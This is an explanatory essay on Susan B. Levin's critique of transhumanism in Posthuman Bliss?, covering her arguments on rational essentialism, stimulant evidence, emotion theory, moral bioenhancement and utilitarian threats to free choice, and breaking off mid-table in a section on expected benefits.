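# Susan B. Levin's critique of transhumanism in Posthuman Bliss?

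## Who is Susan B. Levin, and what does Posthuman Bliss? argue against?

Susan B. Levin is a philosopher at Smith College who works on ancient Greek philosophy and on bioethics, the study of the moral questions that medicine and the life sciences raise. Her third book, *Posthuman Bliss? The Failed Promise of Transhumanism* (Oxford University Press, 2021), argues against transhumanism, the view that humanity should use science and technology to surpass its biological limits. She argues that the whole project rests on mistakes about the mind, what makes a life good, politics and knowledge, and that people should reject it now, before they put serious money into it. Her position is stronger than that of some other critics, who would be content if governments regulated the new technologies and spread their benefits fairly.

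### From Plato to bioethics

Levin came to this subject through her work on Plato. Smith College's page *Susan B. Levin* lists two earlier books: *The Ancient Quarrel between Philosophy and Poetry Revisited* (2001), on Plato and the Greek literary tradition, and *Plato's Rivalry with Medicine* (2014), which took about eight years. She began teaching a course on medical ethics in 2006, as Falla reported in *How Plato Speaks to Contemporary Bioethics* (2015), and her teaching and research developed together.

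The 2014 book asks who has the authority to pronounce on human nature and on *eudaimonia*, the Greek word for a flourishing life, a question the later book takes up again. Doctors in classical Greece claimed some of that authority. A review of *Plato's Rivalry with Medicine* in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* (2015) sets out Levin's reading of Plato's response. In the *Gorgias*, medicine is a model *technê*, a rational discipline with its own subject matter and a good purpose, though it ranks below philosophy because the body ranks below the soul. In the *Symposium*, Plato grows wary of doctors who stray beyond their field. By the *Republic*, he has quietly stopped treating medicine as a *technê*, and infallible philosopher-rulers decide everything that bears on flourishing, including which patients deserve treatment. Plato reverses much of this in the *Laws*, his last dialogue. He now thinks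 that even the best people make mistakes and that ordinary citizens can judge more than he had allowed, so medicine regains its standing, and doctors and patients work out treatment together.

In *Plato and contemporary bioethics* (2014), an essay for Oxford University Press's blog, Levin concluded that people care about the hard questions of bioethics because of what they mean for human flourishing, and that the technology is secondary. She ended the essay by naming radical human enhancement as a debate in which Plato could help.

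Levin then published several articles on that debate. Her encyclopedia entry "Transhumanism and Enhancement" appeared in the same month as the essay, and a paper on cognitive enhancement followed in 2016. In *Antiquity's Missive to Transhumanism* (2017), Levin argues that transhumanists who claim common ground with Prometheus, Plato and Aristotle misuse all three. She also wrote two book chapters on reproduction, one about enhancing future children (2017) and one about Anglo-American eugenics (2018). She reused the title of the second for chapter 5 of *Posthuman Bliss?*.

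By the end of 2017, Levin was writing the book. In the American Philosophical Association's *APA Member Interview*, she sided with the "bioconservatives", who oppose remaking human beings by technology, in rejecting transhumanism altogether. But she thought a real refutation had to examine transhumanism's commitments about mind, ethics, politics and knowledge more deeply than anyone had yet done. She also does not accept all of the bioconservatives' premises. Some of them argue that enhancement would violate a human essence, a "Factor X" or a "giftedness" of human life. According to Singh, in *Book Review* (2022), Levin finds that appeal insupportable in her first chapter.

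### Which transhumanism?

The word "enhancement" can refer to anything from doping in sport to technologies not yet invented. *Bioenhancement* means using drugs, genetic changes or other biological means to raise human capacities beyond treating disease. A student with no attention deficit diagnosis who takes a stimulant before an exam is attempting bioenhancement. *Radical enhancement* is bioenhancement so great that it would produce beings that count as a higher kind. Such a being is called a *posthuman*, and its capacities, such as reasoning or lifespan, would far exceed what any present human could reach.

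Levin uses "transhumanism" to mean the advocacy of radical enhancement, which is narrower than common usage. The Christian Transhumanist Association, for example, defines it as the use of science and technology to improve the world, including humanity. Levin (2024), in *The Less Visible Side of Transhumanism Is Dangerously Un-radical*, points out that this definition would include vaccination and better public transport. Drawing on phrases from the British philosopher John Harris, she counts an author as a transhumanist if they urge radical forms of enhancement and see nothing problematic in ceasing to be human, whether or not they accept the label. She adds that transhumanists of this type consider it irrational to settle for less than the maximum a given technology allows.

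The definition contains some interpretation. A person could want several centuries of healthy life and a far better memory without believing that these would place anyone on a higher plane of being. Levin can reply that some advocates do write of "godlike" successors, and that this ranking makes their case urgent. Advocates are also more cautious in places than her descriptions suggest. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, a statement on the movement's website, disclaims any belief that progress is inevitable and accepts that the same technologies could do serious harm.

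The main opponents are these:

- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who, as Sorgner notes in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, cofounded the World Transhumanist Association. His "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" and "Letter from Utopia" praise posthuman life itself.

- Julian Savulescu, who appears in two partnerships. With Guy Kahane he defends the Principle of Procreative Beneficence, on which parents should aim to have the child expected to enjoy the most well-being. With Ingmar Persson, in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), he defends moral bioenhancement, the use of biological means to strengthen dispositions such as altruism and a sense of justice, because they fear that humanity will otherwise destroy itself.

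- John Harris, who counts a condition as harmful by comparison with the available alternatives. On that view, leaving a capacity unenhanced can be a harm.

- Max More, who wants to remove all limits on lifespan, whether by biology or by "uploading" a mind to a computer.

- Gregory Stock, a biophysicist who argues for the genetic modification of future children.

Levin's later work adds the philosopher Mark Walker and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for the medical defeat of ageing.

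Levin's targets hold a range of views. Singh lists libertarian, democratic, "extropian" and "singularitarian" strands among them, and according to the website Critical Posthumanism, transhumanists have reached no consensus on what humanity should become. Some look to a merger with computers, others to a wholly biological future. These differences affect which transhumanists each of Levin's arguments applies to. In *Playing to lose* (2021), another essay for Oxford University Press's blog, she acknowledges that moral bioenhancement entered the transhumanist literature only in 2008 and that its advocacy has been closely tied to Persson and Savulescu. Refuting their proposal would not undermine Bostrom's hopes for cognition or de Grey's for lifespan. In a review of *Posthuman Bliss?*, Landry (2021) notes that some of the criticisms apply to some thinkers but not others, though he finds that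 Levin mostly handles the shift between individual thinkers and the movement as a whole well.

### Why Levin does not begin with safety or inequality

Most public worry about enhancement concerns its results, such as that the technology may prove unsafe or that only the rich may get it. Levin thinks these objections matter but are limited, and she explains why in both the American Philosophical Association's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* and an interview with Ebbets (2021), *The Debate Over Transhumanism*.

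Critics who object to radical enhancement only because it would widen inequality or be unsafe have no reason left to refuse it once those problems are solved. A large enough subsidy would solve the first, and more research and regulation may solve the second. By spending the whole argument on how to manage technologies that do not exist, these critics also half grant that somebody should develop them. Levin calls this an "unearned argumentative edge" for advocates of enhancement.

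Levin first asks whether a society may commit massive resources to the targeted pursuit of radical enhancement at all, let alone whether it must. She borrows Plato's remark in the *Republic* that people always practise what they value and neglect what they do not. A decision to fund the project would shape what later generations are able to value, and past some point the species could not reverse it. Levin also told Ebbets that the pursuit of posthumanity would need abundant public funding, which governments could then no longer spend on proven measures in education or on clean air and water.

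This seems right about the order of the questions, but the argument from scarcity is less secure. It hardly applies to private money, and Levin's 2024 article itself mentions Calico Labs and Altos Labs, companies with an interest in longevity whose launches involved Larry Page of Google and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. It may also be hard to separate acceptable from unacceptable research in a laboratory. Levin supports work on particular diseases that become common with age and opposes making the abolition of ageing the main goal of medicine, yet one experiment can serve both aims. Asking what else the money could buy also still involves weighing consequences. Levin just does so earlier, when the project's chance of success matters as much as the value of what it promises.

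### Two layers of argument

The book contests both the value and the chance. Stripped down, its case consists of two claims:

1. Even if science could produce posthumans, people would have no good reason to want this.

2. Science cannot produce them in the way that transhumanists expect.

Levin's first claim is philosophical. The publisher's description of *Posthuman Bliss?* states that her philosophical conclusions would stand even if the technology worked, and Levin told Ebbets that these objections to the ideal itself ultimately take precedence for her. She argues that transhumanists hold an extreme form of rational essentialism, the view that reason is what defines human beings and gives them worth, and so they leave emotion no necessary place in a good life. She also argues that they assume more of a prized capacity is always better, without defending any ends the capacity would serve.

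The second claim is scientific, and it took up more of the book than Levin had planned. She had expected to write mostly philosophy, but found the opposing side's scientific claims so cursory that she turned to psychology, genetics and neuroscience to answer them. *Susan B. Levin's "Posthuman Bliss?"* (2021), a short post for a blog that asks writers to discuss page 99 of their books, gives an example. Persson and Savulescu cite the effects of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, as evidence that moral bioenhancement is already a practice as well as a theoretical possibility. Levin replies that they conflate two claims. Nobody disputes that biological measures can affect behaviour in some way, but this does not establish the much stronger claim that such measures could improve character in precisely the ways the programme needs. Levin concludes that Persson and Savulescu lack a practical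 proof of concept, meaning a working example, and then argues that they also lack a theoretical one, meaning a credible account of how human biology would permit moral bioenhancement.

Levin makes this part of her argument in a weaker and a stronger form. At times she claims only that transhumanists have not supplied the proof of concept they advertise. Elsewhere in the same post she writes that humans are "simply not neurobiologically or genetically constituted" for the required sort of manipulation. The weaker claim puts the burden of proof on the people asking for the money, and a careful look at their own examples is enough to support it. The stronger claim is a forecast about all future biology. Findings about a few brain chemicals and the genetics of complex traits can make it plausible but hardly settle it, so a reader can accept the weaker claim and stay undecided about the stronger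 one.

The layers also support each other at one point. Levin thinks that many transhumanists reason as utilitarians, who hold that only well-being has value in itself and that one should maximize it. Utilitarians standardly tie duties to what science can provide at a given time. Levin argues that if science cannot provide radical enhancement, then even on utilitarian grounds nobody has a duty to pursue it. Landry judges that her strongest point is arguably a closely related one, that transhumanism fails on utilitarian grounds once the probability of success is considered. That may well be her strongest point, but it depends wholly on the second claim. A convincing demonstration of large and safe cognitive enhancement would refute it and leave Levin with only the philosophical objections.

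### The plan of the book

*An Aristotelian Resistance Against Transhumanism* (Martinelli, 2022) describes the book as a confrontation with an entire worldview, and its chapters fit that description. In chapter 1, Levin attacks transhumanists' elevation of reason and their use of stimulant drugs as evidence for cognitive enhancement. In chapter 2, she challenges their picture of the mind with Aristotle and appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from a person's evaluation of what a situation means for them. Chapter 3 is a critique of moral bioenhancement. In chapter 4, she argues that utilitarian reasoning undermines the promise of free choice, and in chapter 5 she compares transhumanism with Anglo-American eugenics. Chapter 6 traces transhumanists' confidence to what Levin calls the informational view, the belief that reality and knowledge consist of separable, manipulable units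 of information. Chapter 7 offers an alternative based on virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle that starts from good character and a flourishing life.

*Posthuman Bliss?* targets biological enhancement throughout. Bostrom is now better known for *Superintelligence* (2014), on machines that outperform people at nearly everything, but Levin's book mainly addresses his writing on human enhancement. Computing appears chiefly as history, in chapter 6, where Levin argues that the computer age led biologists to treat genes as a code and the brain as a logical machine. She had dealt with artificial intelligence more directly in *The Future of Knowing and Values* (2017), which links AI-centred transhumanism to mass data collection, arguing that both share the belief that knowledge is informational and technology is value-neutral. She returned to machines in a 2026 book chapter,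 "Why Machines Cannot Instantiate Virtue Ethics".

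## Could biotechnology raise reason, remove bad emotions and make people more moral?

In the first three chapters of *Posthuman Bliss?*, Levin examines a view of the mind that she finds behind all the proposed enhancements. On this view, the mind consists of separate parts, so technology could increase reasoning and altruism and eliminate anger and grief. Levin argues that minds do not work like this, and that people would lose something valuable if they did.

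### Do transhumanists put reason first?

Levin accuses transhumanists of rational essentialism. They mock their critics for believing in a human essence, but she thinks they believe in one too, namely reason. In her summary for the American Philosophical Association, she says that they use "reason" and "cognition" interchangeably and define cognition as acquiring, processing and using information. She thinks this definition is too narrow, because it leaves out the creativity and insight that philosophy and scientific discovery depend on. Transhumanists also treat unpleasant emotions as defects.

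Martinelli grants that Levin shows how one could describe transhumanism as essentialist, but he does not think she shows that a transhumanist has to be an essentialist. A transhumanist could instead be a constructivist, who thinks human nature is whatever people make of it.

This objection seems right, though it weakens Levin's argument only a little. She can drop the word "essence" and still criticize transhumanists' values, because they prize reason far above everything else, whatever they think humans are.

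Even that complaint fits Bostrom poorly. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, names healthspan, cognition and emotion as three "general central capacities", and says that raising any one of them far enough could make a being posthuman. His "cognition" includes the capacity to appreciate music, humour, eroticism and spirituality, as well as memory and deduction. He says cognition and emotion overlap. The person he imagines partway through the change feels deeper affection for loved ones and still gets angry when anger is "truly justified and constructive".

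Levin has some evidence for her critique. Bostrom speculates that differently built minds might be guided by gradients of pleasure alone, rather than by pleasure and pain as humans are, and he cites David Pearce for the idea. Pearce, as Singh notes, proposes to eradicate suffering by genetic engineering. But a person who wants this ranks pleasure first, and if that is a mistake, it is a different one from ranking reason first.

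John Harris is a better example. He calls the enhancement of sympathy "ethically otiose" because he thinks a person only has to know what is right and that they ought to do it. Persson and Savulescu quote this remark in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) and reply that moral action needs motivating emotion as well as judgement. All three are among Levin's main targets, but Persson and Savulescu agree with her, not with Harris, on the role of emotion.

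### What stimulants do for healthy people

Levin says that transhumanists treat stimulants as proof that drugs can already improve cognition. Many people share this belief. *Beyond attention*, a 2026 study of methylphenidate (Ritalin), cites a global survey in which 14% of the general population reported taking such drugs in the past year to improve performance, up from 5% in 2015.

Stimulants produce only small cognitive gains in healthy adults. In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) pooled 47 studies that compared a stimulant with a placebo in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. They divided each difference in average scores by the spread of the scores. On this scale, 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.5 as a moderate one.

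| Drug | Overall effect | Where it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), inhibitory control (0.27) |
| Modafinil | 0.12 | Updating of memory (0.28) |
| Dextroamphetamine | None found | None found |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.21 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Even this gain may not carry over to real life. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, split 75 participants into three groups. One took the drug before studying, another took it before the exam a day later, and the third took only placebos. They found no improvement in exam performance.

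Levin also claims that stimulants involve trade-offs, have effects that depend on a person's starting ability, can harm creativity, and may work through motivation. The evidence for the claims about starting ability and motivation is fairly good. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used the knapsack problem, in which people try to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag of limited capacity. Participants took longer, made more moves and packed less valuable bags on methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine or modafinil than on placebo. People who had performed above average tended to end up below it, and vice versa. The drugs seem to have made people try harder and search more randomly.

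The evidence on trade-offs and creativity is more mixed. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, tested 48 men, each once on placebo and once on methylphenidate, modafinil or caffeine. A day after learning 72 words, the methylphenidate group remembered about 21 of them, against 14 on placebo. Their reasoning and working memory did not improve, but nothing got worse. Their scores for thinking of unusual uses for an object rose slightly, but not by a statistically reliable amount. With only 16 men per drug, the trial could easily have missed a moderate loss. Trade-offs appear in research on electrical brain stimulation. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment in which stimulating one brain area helped people to learn numerical material but made their use of it less automatic, while stimulating another area had the opposite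 effect.

Levin is right that stimulants are a poor proof of concept for radical enhancement. Helping a student stay interested in a dull task for longer is not progress toward a posthuman intellect. But the weak effects of these drugs are also poor evidence that every other method must fail.

### What is anger?

Suppose a colleague presents your work as her own and you become angry. On a *basic-emotion* theory, her act triggers one of a small set of inherited responses, each with its own typical expression, bodily changes and brain mechanisms. A *dual-process* theory divides the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one. The fast system produces an angry impulse to shout, which you restrain by reasoning with the slow one. Both theories make it natural to think of anger as a component that an engineer might remove.

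According to appraisal theory, the anger comes from your evaluation that she has wronged you, that she is responsible, and that you could do something about it. If you then learn that she credited you on an earlier slide, the anger may turn into embarrassment because your evaluation has changed.

Levin favours the psychologist Klaus Scherer's model of emotion. On this model, a person continually checks whether an event matters to them, what it means for their goals, whether they can cope with it, and how it fits their standards. The results alter the body, the face, the urge to act and the conscious feeling, and these changes influence further checks. The emotion is the whole coordinated process. Levin likes the model because it does not treat cognition as a separate compartment.

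Levin finds a forerunner in Aristotle, who defined anger in the *Rhetoric* as a painful desire for revenge at an apparent slight. Anger therefore involves judging that a slight has happened. Aristotle also ranked reason highest, but in a passage that Martinelli quotes, Levin says his aim was "attaining balance" among human capacities, including "harmony of aims", rather than eliminating all of them except reason.

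Levin writes that appraisal theory has "superseded" its rivals "on the merits", which is too strong. Basic-emotion theory still has active defenders. Psychological constructionists, such as Lisa Feldman Barrett, also reject dedicated emotion circuits, but they hold that people build emotions from more general ingredients using learned concepts. Levin's more modest claim that emotion and reasoning interact throughout the brain is easier to defend, and many researchers on all sides accept it.

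Her best point here needs only the modest claim. If anger involves judging that someone has done wrong, then removing the capacity for anger might also damage people's ability to notice and resist injustice. Biotechnology could still change emotions that are interwoven with judgment, as antidepressants do, but it is implausible that it could remove one emotion and leave everything else as it was.

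### The argument from catastrophe

Persson and Savulescu's case for moral bioenhancement starts from fear of extinction. Condensed from Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, it runs as follows:

1. Human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools, so people care most about those close to them and about the near future.

2. Causing great harm is easier than doing equal good. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever get the chance to save as many.

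3. Technology is giving more and more people the means to cause "Ultimate Harm", which would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever.

4. In a huge population, a few people will want to use those means.

5. Moral education works too slowly. People have improved little since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, compared with the progress of their technology.

6. Altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis, so biomedical treatment could in principle strengthen them.

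7. Humanity should therefore look for such treatments urgently, alongside traditional methods.

They admit that the techniques are "not imminent" and might arrive too late.

Levin's scientific objections apply to step 6. Persson and Savulescu support this step with similarities between identical twins and with evidence that women are on average more empathetic than men. These findings may show that biology influences altruism, but they do not identify anything a doctor could adjust. Levin also stresses that genes affect traits like kindness only indirectly.

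There is also a gap between steps 4 and 7. If the danger comes from a few people, raising average altruism a little would not remove it. The treatment would have to reach nearly everyone, which explains the pressure to make it compulsory, and work on the people least inclined to altruism.

### Oxytocin and serotonin

Oxytocin is a hormone involved in social bonding. A review of Michael Hauskeller's book *Better Humans?* mentions that exposure to oxytocin led proposers to make more generous offers in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Hauskeller worries that such a drug could worsen other behaviour, or have bad collective results unless everyone took it.

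The most famous oxytocin experiment has not replicated well. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues let players send money to a stranger, who received three times the amount and could choose whether to return any. Of the 29 senders who had inhaled oxytocin, 13 sent the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 who had inhaled a placebo. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the test with 677 participants and found no overall effect on trust.

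Even a reliable effect might not be a moral improvement. Reviewers report Levin's objection that oxytocin can sharpen the division between a person's own group and outsiders. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* raises a similar concern about empathy in general, which may make people kinder to their own group and harsher towards others. This is a serious difficulty for Persson and Savulescu, who themselves blame humanity's problems partly on such favouritism.

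Serotonin presents a different problem. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin's activity. The volunteers became more reluctant to approve of harming one person to save several, and less likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Rejecting an unfair offer is a way of enforcing fairness, so the drug seems to have strengthened one moral disposition while weakening another. Someone who cares most about avoiding harm may still consider that an improvement.

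These results support Levin's distinction between changing behaviour and improving character. *Beyond attention* also supports it. According to the paper's title, methylphenidate reduces dishonesty in healthy adults. Lying less while on a drug is worth studying, but an honest person tells the truth for good reasons and across many situations.

### Does virtue require the freedom to do wrong?

Levin's philosophical objection would apply even to a drug that worked. She argues that people become virtuous through habit and reflection, and that a virtuous person understands why someone might act badly. According to Singh, she thinks motivation supplied from outside can remove the inner struggle through which people make good motives their own. Harris had already made a related objection in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, where he defended the freedom to do wrong, or the "freedom to fall".

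Persson and Savulescu reply to Harris that moral enhancement would leave people free on either of two views of freedom. If people can be free even when prior causes fully determine their choices, enhancement just causes them to do what they believe is good more often, as already happens with very good people. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines their choices, no enhancement can be completely effective, and some freedom always remains. In their later paper, they add that enhanced sympathy would respond to reasons, such as another person's suffering, rather than arise at random.

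Persson and Savulescu also defend a more extreme thought experiment, the "God Machine", a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes a person's mind just before they decide to commit murder, torture or rape. It does not prevent lesser wrongs such as petty theft. They say that the machine does not count as moral enhancement, because it improves nobody's motives, and that it may never exist. But they think its benefits would outweigh the loss of freedom. Robert Sparrow replies in *Better living through chemistry* that such a machine could make people unfree even if it never intervened, because they would live under someone else's power.

 

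The reply to Harris is mostly convincing on freedom. It also counts against part of Levin's case, since Aristotle himself distinguished the virtuous person, who does right gladly, from the self-controlled person, who has to struggle. It is less effective against her point about habit and reflection, because knowing when anger is fair, and how much of it, takes experience that more sympathy cannot supply. Persson and Savulescu accept that sympathy needs sound judgement to guide it, and that justice requires anger in proportion to the offence.

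This leaves room for a drug that assists moral education, much as medication can help a patient benefit from therapy. But such a gentle treatment would probably not stop the rare person who wants to destroy the world. A treatment strong enough to do that would be more like the God Machine. Levin similarly argues that Persson and Savulescu have two different agendas, strengthening good attitudes and eliminating terrible acts, and that their utilitarian commitments favour whichever prevents extinction most efficiently.

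### Is biology a code?

Levin thinks this confidence rests on the informational view, which she traces to the Second World War and the years after it, when scientists took a new vocabulary from cryptology and early computing. Martinelli lists works she discusses, including Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 paper on the logic of nervous activity and James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 work on DNA. Levin says the first attempts to apply information theory to biology failed, but scientists kept the concept of information and applied it to DNA. In time people forgot that "cracking" the genetic "code" was a metaphor. If a genome really were a program, a skilled programmer could rewrite it to produce more intelligence.

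This history does not by itself refute the view, since a good idea can come from a wartime codebreaking office. The word "code" is also close to literal in one narrow use, because particular triplets of DNA letters correspond to particular amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The error is to infer from this that a genome contains separate, editable instructions for intelligence or kindness. Levin also cannot easily reject computational thinking altogether, because she draws on a 2009 paper by Scherer whose title includes the claim that emotions "require a dynamic computational architecture".

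More importantly, enhancement does not depend on the informational view. Farmers bred faster horses for centuries without any theory of genes. Roberts and colleagues note that two of the three main stimulants slightly improve cognition, though nobody knows exactly how. Rejecting the view gives us less reason to expect precise, predictable control, but it leaves open what people might achieve by trial and error.

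Levin has a further argument, based on Immanuel Kant, that would close this gap if it worked. Kant held that the human mind sets the conditions for all human thought and experience. Levin concludes that it is irrational to trust human reason to create beings who transcend humanity. But making something does not always require understanding it. No understanding was needed for evolution to produce human minds, so Kant's limits on thought do not obviously limit what people could create. They might, however, leave people unable to tell in advance whether the result would be an improvement. Trial and error on future children would be much more troubling than the controlled engineering that transhumanists describe.

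## Would radical enhancement remain a free choice?

When critics worry about experiments on future children, transhumanists often reply that parents would make the decisions and governments would stay out of them. Levin thinks that transhumanists cannot consistently give this reply. Her 2021 essay for Oxford University Press contains a short version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

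1. When transhumanists want to distance themselves from the eugenicists of the past, they say that enhancement would be a personal choice.

2. When they want to show that enhancement is worth having, they argue as utilitarians. It would produce more well-being, so refusing it is irrational or even wrong.

3. Utilitarians cannot value autonomy for its own sake. It matters to them only as far as it produces well-being.

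4. Utilitarians move easily from moral duties to legal ones, because they judge laws by the same standard as private acts.

5. So if people accepted the case for enhancement, governments would have a reason to require it. This would put liberal democracy at risk, since personal autonomy is one of its foundations.

Levin thinks most transhumanists take the second step without noticing or admitting it, and that a reader who found it convincing would have little reason left to respect anyone's refusal of enhancement. She does not accuse them of secretly wanting a dictatorship.

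### One decision, two standards

Suppose a clinic can safely improve a future child's memory, reasoning and lifespan. A couple could buy the whole package, only the better memory, or nothing. Under procedural autonomy, a choice is legitimate because it is the couple's own, so all three options are acceptable. But under the Principle of Procreative Beneficence, only the option with the most expected well-being is acceptable, unless there is a tie.

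Levin assumes that the full set of enhancements would be the best choice. But a child who was very different from everyone else could be lonely, so enhancing only the child's memory might be best. Even then, the couple would be no freer, because there would still be only one right choice.

Like Harris, Savulescu treats a missed benefit as a harm. Levin quotes a 2005 article in which he claims that parents who fail to improve a child's capacities harm the child, just as they would by giving the child a toxic substance that reduced those capacities. This matters politically because liberal states already intervene when parents harm their children.

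Levin's contrast requires the principle to state an obligation, not just a reason. In the abstract of *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance of the best life*, Savulescu and Kahane say only that couples have "a significant moral reason" to choose such a child, although they use the word "obligation" in the title. Sparrow accuses Savulescu of conflating the two in an earlier paper, and points out that even very good parents do not do everything that would be best for their children. If the principle only supplies a reason, the cost of treatment or a religious conviction could outweigh it, and more than one option may be acceptable. If it states an obligation, Sparrow thinks it is much closer to the old eugenics than Savulescu acknowledges.

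Levin also complains that transhumanists have no clear account of well-being. Martinelli suggests that she overlooks one in a passage she quotes herself, where Harris says we should remove any condition that "someone has a strong rational preference not to be in". Well-being could then mean how rationally desirable a person's condition is. This would make the idea clearer, but it would also help Levin's main argument, because somebody would have to judge which preferences are rational. Some deaf people do not want to hear, for example, and on this account their wishes would not settle whether hearing would improve their well-being.

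### Does a moral duty have to become a law?

Savulescu and Kahane think the state should leave parents alone even when they choose wrongly. Levin replies that the utilitarian basis of their principle of procreative beneficence undermines this separation between what parents ought to choose and what the state may make them choose.

Her reply is too quick. A utilitarian can think an act is wrong and still oppose a law against it, because officials make mistakes and abuse their powers, and people resent the intrusion. John Stuart Mill defended personal freedom on utilitarian grounds in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that adults usually know their own interests better than officials do, and that society learns from people living in different ways. The second point applies well to enhancement. If parents make different choices, others can see which ones turn out badly, whereas a mandate could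 spread one mistake through a whole generation.

Mill's defence of liberty protects the choices parents make for their children less than the choices people make for themselves. He thought the state should make parents educate their children and could legitimately forbid couples to marry if they could not support a family. In *Human Genetic Enhancements*, Bostrom (2003) likewise considers a libertarian approach less appropriate in reproduction than elsewhere, because the future child has the most at stake and cannot consent.

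In *A not so new eugenics*, Robert Sparrow finds a tension in Harris and Savulescu's work similar to the one Levin describes. Harris and Savulescu approach enhancement as consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and consequentialists have long demanded radical social reform. One would expect the two to want the state to encourage or even require better babies, yet both leave the decision to individuals.

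The utilitarian case for liberty is real, but it weakens as enhancement becomes safer and more reliable, which is what transhumanists hope for. Levin can therefore fairly say that people who argue this way cannot promise that the choice will stay free, though she has not shown that they must want to end that freedom.

Step 3 also fits some of her opponents badly. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, add a sense of justice to the utilitarian's concern for total well-being, because the greatest total might leave some people much worse off than others. When discussing their imaginary God Machine, they also say that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and that only preventing something worse can justify it, though they are fairly willing to let safety outweigh freedom.

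### Fluoride, vaccines and compulsory morality

Persson and Savulescu are Levin's best example because they argue openly for compulsion. In 2008 they wrote that if moral bioenhancement became safe and effective, its use should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water". They hold this view because they fear that a few people could destroy civilization. The philosopher Vojin Rakić has defended a voluntary version, but the people most likely to cause a catastrophe are among the least likely to volunteer.

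According to *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters*, Persson and Savulescu do not rule out giving people moral bioenhancement without their informed consent, and think this would work best with children. Parker Crutchfield argues that moral bioenhancement should be covert as well as compulsory.

Savulescu, Douglas and Persson, in *Reply to Commentaries*, say that moral bioenhancement can preserve autonomy even when it restricts the freedom to act wrongly. This is most plausible when a person autonomously chooses a treatment that weakens a desire which was restricting their autonomy, as when a man takes a drug to calm violent urges that he hates. A compulsory programme would not meet the condition of autonomous choice. They add that moral bioenhancement could sometimes be justified even when it undermines autonomy.

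The effect on democracy is clearest in the God Machine example. Persson and Savulescu imagine an elected assembly that reviews which acts the machine should prevent. But if its members were about to permit the killing or torture of innocent people, the machine would change their minds. Persson and Savulescu admit that this "sets limits to democracy", and reply that democracies make terrible mistakes. Constitutions also restrain majorities, but citizens can argue for amending them and then do so, whereas these legislators could not even complete the decision to permit such acts.

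Levin thinks fluoride and vaccines are poor comparisons for moral bioenhancement. These measures fit within liberal democracy partly because they leave some room for refusal. Most American states, for example, allow religious exemptions from vaccine requirements for schoolchildren. Persson and Savulescu could not allow exemptions, since a single untreated person might cause the disaster they want to prevent. Unlike fluoride, moral bioenhancement would also alter the motives with which people judge their government, including its enhancement programme.

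Other authors use such analogies for cognitive enhancement. Sarah Chan and Harris compare healthy people who would benefit from stimulants with healthy people who need vaccines. Neil Levy has argued that requiring drugs that improve general thinking should be no more controversial than teaching logic. Levin infers that anyone who uses these examples also relies on a utilitarian justification. This does not follow, because one can defend compulsory vaccination on the ground that nobody has a right to expose others to a serious infection, without wanting to maximize anything. That defence would not extend to cognitive enhancement, because a person with an ordinary memory does not endanger anyone.

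Levin also warns that calling something "public health" can remove it from normal political debate. Landry wrote in November 2021 that the pandemic called for another look at this claim, but he did not say whether it supported her, and the evidence seems mixed. The label gave governments more power, and they closed schools and businesses very quickly. But people still argued bitterly about nearly every measure, and in January 2022 the US Supreme Court blocked a federal rule that would have made large employers require vaccination or testing.

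None of this is close to policy. In *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (2014), Specker, Focquaert and colleagues reviewed 85 publications. They concluded that many authors overestimated what was feasible and that the literature paid remarkably little attention to safety and side effects. They recommended discussing treatments for specific moral disorders instead of plans for all of humanity.

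### What Bostrom wrote about pressure

Levin says that Bostrom favours pressuring individuals, through areas such as health insurance and education, as an interim tactic to prepare society for legal mandates. Her likely source is *Human Genetic Enhancements*, which does not quite support this claim.

Bostrom writes that the best policy for the foreseeable future may be not to make any genetic enhancements mandatory by law, except perhaps in extreme cases with no alternative treatment. He lists ways a society could encourage some enhancements and discourage others, including subsidies, taxes, insurance rules, education and social approval. He would discourage those that only give a competitive advantage, since nobody would be better off if, for instance, every child grew two inches taller. He does not describe any of these measures as preparation for mandates. Levin also takes his phrase "political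 realities" to refer to obstacles to requirements, but Bostrom uses it to express doubt about whether encouragement and subsidies would work in practice.

Still, his objections to mandates are mostly practical. People disagree about enhancement, and he doubts that the "social climate" is ready, but both could change. He also remarks that a society willing to restrict reproductive freedom to reduce inequality might as well make some enhancements obligatory for all children. He offers this as one possibility, and says that people who consider reproductive freedom too precious to restrict should accept neither bans nor requirements. The paper does not recommend compulsion or rule it out.

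### Is radical enhancement a good bet?

Levin argues that even utilitarians have no duty to fund a project so unlikely to succeed, but this depends on the size of the benefit as well as the odds. The invented numbers below illustrate this. A government can spend its budget on schools and clean water or on radical enhancement, and it measures the results in units of well-being. The expected benefit is the chance of success multiplied by the benefit if the project succeeds.

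| Project | Chance of success | Benefit if it succeeds | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
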